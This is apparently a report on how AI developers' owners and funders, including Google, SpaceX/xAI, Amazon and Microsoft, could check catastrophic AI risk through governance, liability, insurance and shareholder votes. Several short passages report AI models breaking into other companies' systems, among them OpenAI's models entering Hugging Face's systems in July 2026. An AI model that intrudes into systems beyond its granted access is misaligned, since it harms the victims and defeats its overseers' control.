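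DeepMind was in a weak position to negotiate with Google. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). A large income of its own would have helped DeepMind bargain with Google, whatever the fund's purpose.

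Google ended the talks in April 2021, as Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. Hassabis told staff on a video call. The founders had asked for a check on Google. Instead, he told staff, an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*. Suleyman, who had by then moved to Google, was a member.

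In remarks that Kirsch quotes, Hassabis decided to shift the energy from "the trustless negotiation" to "creating real trust", and concluded that "safety isn't about governance structures". The events at OpenAI in 2023 partly support him, since its directors had almost complete legal power and still lost within five days. But trust gives an employee no way to stop an employer who changes course. TBPN Digest reported that Hassabis told Mallaby he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward.

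In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Google DeepMind describes the result as "a single, focused team" under Hassabis. He moved researchers onto shared projects with defined goals, and within two and a half years Google's Gemini models outranked OpenAI's on benchmarks. The merger took away most of DeepMind's remaining independence but gave Hassabis far more influence over what Google released.

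### Who can stop a release at Google

Google set out its rules for dangerous models in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the February 2025 version, if a model reaches a critical level of ability, such as being able to help substantially with a cyberattack, Google can release it only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" has approved the case that it is safe. The framework names three such bodies: an AGI safety council (which Legg leads), a responsibility and safety council, and a compliance council for all of Google.

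All three are inside the company. Hassabis ranks above them, followed by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and then Alphabet's board. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they can replace the directors. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, with no duty to balance profit against a public purpose. Only a court or a government can halt a release from outside this chain of command.

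The councils may have delayed models without announcing it, but Google has given no known account of their decisions like the one OpenAI's committee chair gave in court. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that a governance expert called the report "meager". Two weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had published a 145-page paper on AGI that warned of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity".

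### The Pentagon contract

In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped the promise in 2025, in a post Hassabis co-wrote. The next year it signed a contract that let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose. Critics say this includes autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the deal and resigned when he failed. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he asked many senior people for help and nearly all of them declined. More than 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner also wrote to Hassabis, who referred him to two policy staff. He says they let his proposal sit until Google had signed. Hassabis maintains that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to reconcile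 with the post he co-wrote.

Military work is different from catastrophic risk, and Google could argue that an elected government should decide which uses are lawful. But if the reports about the 2014 sale are right, both of the founders' conditions have now lapsed, and nobody could enforce either. Anthropic, which has no parent company, refused to let the military use its models for either purpose. One refusal and one contract can't prove that ownership made the difference, though.

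Hassabis has since asked the government for the kind of outside check he could not get from Google. In a 2026 essay, he proposed an American standards body for frontier developers, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokers regulate themselves. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body could later coordinate a slowdown. Eli Tyre, one of the critics quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, asked whether the body would cover a model that a company never released but used internally to build stronger ones. Google's own councils would still be the main safeguard against the danger from such a model.

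### xAI's short life as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in 2023, although he puts the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% to 20%. He registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, with the stated aim of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". This status required a yearly outside assessment and a public report on the company's impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

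xAI gave up the status in 2024 without announcing it, and seems never to have published a report. The change came to light in 2025, when a legal non-profit examined the company's filings. Even Musk's own lawyer seems to have missed it, because in May 2025 he was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in Musk's case against OpenAI. Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission at a time when his own company had already dropped its legal commitment to one.

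The lawyer's mistake suggests that the status had little effect on how Musk ran the company. xAI merged with his social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX took over both in February 2026. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation. Musk holds shares with ten votes each, and his class of shares elects most of the directors. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, complained that public shareholders would have "little or no voice" in how SpaceX is run (CII (2026)).

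### What SpaceX told investors about AI

SpaceX presented itself to investors largely as an AI company. It estimated that its businesses could compete for $28.5 trillion of sales, 93% of them in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

In the main passages on AI products in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX warns of false or biased answers, deepfakes, breaches of privacy and copyright, and the use of its models for cyberattacks or activities that "threaten people's safety". It adds that governments might restrict AI if people came to see it as "significantly disruptive to society". These passages do not mention extinction or a loss of human control.

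SpaceX said that two modes of its Grok chatbot, which it had deliberately made less restrained, carry "heightened risks", including exploitative imagery. The "Spicy" mode makes racier images and the "Unhinged" mode speaks more harshly. Regulators in several countries were already investigating claims that people had used SpaceX's products to make sexual images of real people and children. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, some of which could come from such complaints, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, a *WIRED* article.

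Anthropic did describe catastrophic risk to its investors, though more mildly than its chief executive does. The gap between Musk's estimate of that risk and SpaceX's main warnings about AI is much wider. SpaceX's lawyers may have reasoned that a risk to everyone is not specific to owning SpaceX shares. They also had little need for the legal protection a warning gives, because an extinction would leave few, if any, shareholders to bring a lawsuit.

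Some investors and campaigners objected to what SpaceX had left out of its IPO filing. The shareholder group SOC Investment Group pointed to the departure of xAI's co-founders and a post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*). Several AI safety groups wrote to investors in May 2026. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who helped write their letter, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of any frontier developer "nearly across the board". Hedley presented this as a financial risk because poor practices could lead to trouble with regulators.

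### A seller's fear and an owner's fear

DeepMind's founders feared the technology they were building and made Google promise to restrain itself when it bought the company. The promise failed because the founders gave up the power to enforce it when they sold. At xAI, Elon Musk both fears the technology and owns the company, so he did not need to bargain with anyone.

Musk's control has the advantage that he could stop a model the same day he decided it was too dangerous, without having to persuade a board or a worried investor. Hassabis would need Google's agreement, at least for a long delay. But whether Musk stops depends entirely on his judgement, and he has an unusual theory of safety. When he launched xAI, he argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would preserve humanity because people are interesting. Nobody has shown that this is true, and no one at SpaceX can make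 him plan for the possibility that it is wrong.

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who founded OpenAI with Musk, foresaw this problem. In September 2017 they wrote to him that the company structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk was afraid that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship". They told Musk that they shared this fear, and that it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator for the same reason. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit. Musk now has roughly the control over xAI that they refused to give him at OpenAI.

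### Does a rich parent make caution easier?

A developer with a rich owner does not have to impress investors every few months, so it should find it easier to delay a product or spend money on research that isn't profitable. DeepMind's first decade supports this. Smith describes a laboratory that had Google's money and hardware and was free to pursue open-ended research, including work on safety. DeepMind produced AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Google also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT appeared, but chose not to release it to the public.

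Competition ended that caution. *Book review* recounts that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced it, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

Lack of money was not why Google rushed in 2023. Alphabet had made a profit of about $60 billion in 2022, mostly from its search engine, which chatbots threatened. A rich parent can free a developer from having to raise money, but it also has an existing business to defend. Google might have moved even faster without its wealth, but the wealth clearly wasn't enough to keep it patient.

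SpaceX is a different kind of parent, because its other businesses don't earn enough to pay for its AI. These are its results for 2025, with X counted as part of the AI business:

| Business | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets and spacecraft | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Satellite internet and mobile | +$4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| AI | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

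In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX's capital spending on AI rose to $7.7 billion, more than one and a half times the whole company's revenue. SpaceX already owed $29 billion. The takeover rescued xAI from its debts but moved the need for outside money to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion from the public in June. Even if SpaceX spent all of that on AI, it would last less than two and a half years at the first-quarter rate. Musk could afford to hold back a model for a few months, but he would still have to persuade investors that AI sales were coming.

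## Liability, insurance and shareholder votes as checks on funders

Limited liability gives investors in SpaceX and Anthropic little financial reason to consider the harm a catastrophe would do to others. That would change if courts could make them pay for the harm, or if insurers charged for the risk in advance. Funders' own shareholders could also object.

### When courts look past the company

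American courts sometimes hold owners liable for a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. An injured party usually has to show that the owner ran the company as an extension of itself, for example by mixing the company's money with its own, and that letting the owner avoid liability would be unjust.

Courts rarely hold shareholders liable for a company's debts just because they kept it short of money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court would not hold him personally liable on those facts alone. In 1991, the law professor Robert Thompson studied about 1,600 cases on whether to "pierce the corporate veil" and hold shareholders liable. He found that courts did so in roughly 40% of them, but never against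 the shareholders of a publicly held company.

Amazon therefore faces little risk of liability as an Anthropic shareholder. A company that owns all of a developer is more exposed. If SpaceX took money out of xAI to keep it from victims, a court might let the victims seek damages from SpaceX. Google sells its Gemini models itself, so anyone harmed by them could sue Google without having to pierce the corporate veil.

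Limited liability doesn't protect a funder from claims about its own conduct. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued Microsoft as well as OpenAI. The estate alleged that ChatGPT had fed the son's delusions, and that Microsoft had approved the release of a version despite knowing that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing. Claims like this give funders a reason to buy shares without checking a developer's models, because a funder that does check them may have to defend those checks in court and faces much more legal risk.

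### Harm larger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by spending $5 billion on a safeguard. The safeguard would save society $100 billion on average, far more than it costs. But a court could take no more than the developer's $1 trillion, so the safeguard would save the developer only $1 billion on average. A funder with 15% of the shares would bear $750 million of the cost to avoid an average loss of $150 million.

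Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it does "judgment-proof". A developer would reach that point with damages well below $1 trillion, because much of its value rests on investors' hope of future profits. A catastrophe would destroy that hope, and victims could collect only the cash and equipment that remained.

Damages should work better for smaller harm, provided the victims can prove their case, which would usually mean showing that the developer had not taken reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio, even though most tugs lacked one. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a cheap and useful test could not excuse itself by pointing out that its rivals had skipped it too.

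### Damages for near misses

A catastrophe may leave no company to sue, but a smaller accident beforehand would. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts use such near misses to charge developers for the larger danger. They would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, even if the developer had not acted maliciously. In simplified form, the award would be

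punitive damages = expected harm too large to collect ÷ chance of a near miss

Suppose a developer's conduct carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion. If the same conduct has a one-in-ten chance of causing a near miss, the court would award $10 billion if one happened. The developer would then pay $1 billion on average, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. The prospect of a $10 billion award would also lower the value of funders' shares while the company could still pay it.

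OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, looks like a case where Weil's proposal could apply. If the break-in had cost Hugging Face $5 million, an ordinary award would cover that sum. Under the proposal, the court would also consider how likely a similar incident was to end in disaster.

The main obstacle is the US Supreme Court, which ruled in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's actual loss. That would limit them to less than $50 million in this example. In 2007 the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. A legislature would probably have more freedom to set such penalties. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, and raising the estimate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 would multiply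 the award by ten. Some catastrophes might also happen without a near miss first, and the threat of an enormous award would give developers a strong reason to conceal any near misses that did occur.

### Making developers buy insurance

An insurer can charge for risk before anyone is hurt. Suppose the law required a developer to carry $50 billion of liability insurance, and its insurer estimated a 1% chance of a full claim each year. The premium would have to be at least $500 million a year. If better security halved the chance of a claim, the premium could fall by $250 million. Shareholders would see the difference in the developer's profits, regardless of their views on extinction risk.

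Insurance can also make a company careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents. This problem is known as moral hazard, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite it. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it less for good practices, make it pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover it. Some have funded safety research or lobbied for stricter laws, but others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to meet requirements superficially and hide information.

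Trout concludes that insurance can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. A phone maker whose batteries catch fire loses sales, so it has a reason to fix them even without an insurer, but an AI developer might lose few customers if its model helped someone attack a power station. Trout also finds that AI developers underinvest in safety research because it is expensive and rivals benefit from the results, and that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

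Trout does not expect a suitable insurance market to appear on its own and proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure. A single specialist insurer would cover a few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want them inspected. A developer could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that it alone owns, because that would only move its own money around.

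Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The design addresses several past failures, since a monopoly insurer has no need to undercut rivals. But a few developers that owned their insurer might agree to be lenient with one another, or use its rules to keep out newcomers. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. And if nobody would sell the required cover, the law would effectively ban frontier AI unless the government provided the cover.

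### Insurers are backing away

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that three large insurers (AIG, Great American and WR Berkley) had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not losses at 10,000 companies at once from a faulty AI system.

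Anthropic told investors that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

Nolan quoted Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity for a catastrophic claim, and the warning is easy to believe. Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at about $700 billion at the end of 2024. All of it would cover 0.7% of a $100 trillion catastrophe, and reinsurers also need that money for hurricanes and earthquakes. Sellers (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain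 losses of other parties.

Strategic funders invested even though nobody had insured the worst outcomes. A mortgage lender would refuse to finance a house that nobody would insure against fire, but unlike these funders, the lender would bear much of the loss.

### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover a large accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit the industry's liability. Each reactor's operator now buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions would cover roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to handle any harm beyond that.

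Operators therefore have a reason to care about one another's safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI developers could similarly earn a cap on their liability by meeting certified safety standards. They also point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if their security was inadequate. An AI developer under the same rule would have to pay if someone stole a poorly guarded model and used it in an attack.

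The drawback of capping liability is that the harm can exceed the cap, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge. The nuclear pool would cover only about a tenth of what Japan's government expects the Fukushima accident to cost. An AI pool would have far fewer members. If five developers each contributed $20 billion, they would raise $100 billion, or a thousandth of a $100 trillion loss.

A nuclear-style scheme could leave some funders less exposed to liability than they are now. The American pool also pays claims against the companies that design and supply reactors. If an AI pool did the same for cloud companies and chip makers, Microsoft would no longer have to worry about paying large damages for its own part in an accident. To avoid this, the law could require strategic funders to pay into the pool.

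### Unlimited liability for shareholders

The American law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a more direct solution in a 1991 article, *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. If a company could not pay everyone it had injured, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their shares, and none would owe more because others could not pay.

If shareholders were liable in proportion to their holdings and Anthropic caused $2 trillion more harm than it could pay for, Amazon, with 14.6% of the shares, would owe $292 billion, about 16 times what it has invested. Someone who had bought 100 Anthropic shares for $8,300 would owe about $15,000. Investors would want to know about this risk before buying, and a reckless developer's share price would fall long before any accident.

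Making shareholders liable for company debts has precedents. Shareholders in Californian companies were liable for debts in proportion to their holdings until 1931, and American Express had publicly traded shares with unlimited liability until 1965. Neither group of shareholders faced claims nearly as large as an AI catastrophe would produce.

The Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that if shareholders were liable for a company's harms, shares would move to investors beyond the reach of American courts, who could outbid everyone else because they would not expect to pay damages. Funders could also lend money instead of buying shares. Amazon still holds convertible notes in Anthropic, and as a lender it would owe victims nothing on those notes unless the law also covered convertible loans. Hansmann and Kraakman proposed fixing liability at an early date, such as when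 managers first learn that large claims are likely, so that shareholders could not escape it by selling when trouble appears.

Unlimited liability would also discourage investment in useful AI, because shareholders would bear the whole cost of a disaster but could not collect most of the public benefits. Even together, Anthropic's shareholders could not pay for a $100 trillion catastrophe.

### What shareholders have voted on

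Shareholders of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet can try to influence how those companies use and fund AI by putting proposals to a vote at annual meetings. Most are only requests, so the board can ignore them even if they pass.

None of the AI proposals in this table passed:

| Company and year | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | 21% |
| Amazon, 2024 | Board committee on AI risks | 10% |
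| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether its checks stop customers using AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | Over 26% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 18.4% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on the data used to train AI | 10.2% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% |
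| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% |

Krist Novoselic, the former Nirvana bassist, presented the proposal at Microsoft's 2023 vote (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft's shareholders will vote on the human rights request again on 8 December 2026. Its 56 sponsors own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper*, 2026), a tiny part of a company worth trillions.

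Average support for shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). One reason may be a political backlash in the United States against investing with social or environmental aims. Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) reported that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage trillions of dollars for clients, had pulled back.

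The latest fall in average support may reflect the mix of proposals more than shareholders' views. Support for the training data request barely changed at Alphabet and Meta between the two years, and support for the climate request at Amazon slipped only from 20.1% to 18.4%. New proposals, including one for a workers' council on AI at Amazon that got 0.001%, pulled the average down.

Alphabet's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals in 2026, mostly arguing that it already had suitable policies. It said its AI principles dealt with misinformation and its existing rules covered training data. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that represents institutional investors, complained that the board had removed clear accountability for AI. The board replied that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The committee met once in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*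 (2026), an analysis of company filings.

None of these proposals, and none of the ten at Alphabet, was about extinction or loss of human control. The three that Alphabet defeated in 2025 concerned free speech, public welfare and human rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). We can't tell from these votes how shareholders would vote on a proposal about catastrophic risk, such as one asking Amazon to make its next payment to Anthropic depend on a safety test.

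### Founders' extra votes

Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so together they can defeat any shareholder proposal. Meta's founder controls about 61% of its votes. The founders' shares carry ten votes each.

The analysis of Alphabet's 2026 meeting estimated how shareholders other than insiders had voted. Shareholders cast about 12.4 billion votes on the training-data proposal, 1.5 billion of them in favour. Shares with ten votes each, nearly all owned by insiders, account for 8.4 billion votes. If all of those went against the proposal, the remaining shareholders cast about 4 billion votes, nearly 38% of them in favour. By the same method, outside support was about 29% for the misinformation report and 12% for the audit committee's new role. These estimates are probably slightly high, because some holders of ten-vote shares may not have voted.

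Official results at Alphabet understate much of the support for shareholder proposals because they include the founders' votes, but the AI proposals would have failed even without those votes. Only the proposal to give every share one vote would have passed. It got 31% in the official count and an estimated 96% among outside shareholders. Alphabet's board defended the current structure as a source of "strategic flexibility".

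Microsoft and Amazon have no such shares, and most of their shareholders voted against the AI proposals. Savers, who usually leave voting to fund managers, might have chosen differently. PensionBee, a British pension provider, found that 45% of its customers supported the proposed AI committee at Amazon, FF News reported.

Companies can also keep some shareholder proposals off the ballot. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12, and SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five. The SEC then stopped reviewing most such requests. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none reached a vote. The SEC has since moved to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, although Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

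### Questions to ask before investing

Pension funds and university endowments often invest in AI through private funds, whose managers choose the companies. Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension trustee, argued in Institutional Investor in 2026 that pension funds and endowments should ask those managers about frontier AI safety before investing. He thinks most investors now ask about bias and privacy, but hardly any ask whether a model might act in ways its developer neither intended nor noticed.

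Calvello would ask a fund manager which safety controls a company has, who outside it can verify them, who has authority to halt a model, and whether anyone has ever used that authority. He would also ask how quickly the fund would learn of a failure and how much it could lose if the company's AI harmed someone else.

His main argument is that trustees must take care with other people's money, which includes asking about dangers a prudent investor would foresee. They already demand audited accounts from borrowers without first settling every argument about the economy. He cites the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 as proof that the danger is foreseeable. His suggestion that failing to ask might breach trustees' legal duty is less convincing, because the duty is mainly to protect savers' returns. A trustee who learned that the fund's own exposure was small could meet that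 duty without doing anything for the public.

Asking about catastrophic risk would still help show whether a fund knowingly accepted it, because outsiders could judge the fund's decision to invest after it received a detailed answer.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls on investors to ask publicly who inside a developer can stop a model, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A proper answer would name a responsible person, give a date and include a number that others could verify. It would also describe a stopping power that someone had used or tested, or admit that nobody had done either.

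By that standard, OpenAI gave part of an answer in Kolter's testimony, and Anthropic has given nothing comparable.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that large investors publish which companies have answered public questions, vote accordingly, and refuse to fund those that won't answer. They argue that this would protect investors' other holdings, because the same funds own the banks, hospitals and manufacturers that use AI. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if the idea were adopted. Their plan also depends on investors who, by their own account, "have priced speed, not risk". Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that public questions will not bind an unwilling developer, and that lasting oversight will need laws.

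### Leverage without control

A pension fund that owns Anthropic shares can ask questions, sell, or sue if it has enough stock, but it can't outvote the founders. Selling puts little pressure on the company because another investor buys the shares and Anthropic keeps the money it raised when it first sold them. A fund has more power before a developer sells new shares, especially if the developer needs the money soon. SpaceX's AI spending makes it more vulnerable to such pressure than Anthropic, which raised more than it immediately needed.

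Lenders can influence borrowers without having votes. They negotiate terms before each loan and can demand repayment or charge more if the borrower breaks them. A pension fund that lends money for data centres could ask for a penalty if the developer using those data centres dropped a promised safeguard. The penalty could resemble the higher interest in Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic. The developer might borrow elsewhere, but it would have to explain why it had refused the term.

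Funds also have more say over Microsoft and Amazon than over the developers those companies finance. A majority of either company's shareholders could replace directors who ignored them, and developers depend on both companies for computing power. But shareholders would first have to agree that safety was worth a lower return, and no AI proposal in the table won much more than a quarter of the vote.

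Large investors could also refuse to buy shares in OpenAI's expected listing until the company publishes its safety committee's powers and explains its past decisions. One pension fund acting alone would probably achieve nothing, since Anthropic had no trouble finding buyers after warning them about existential risk.
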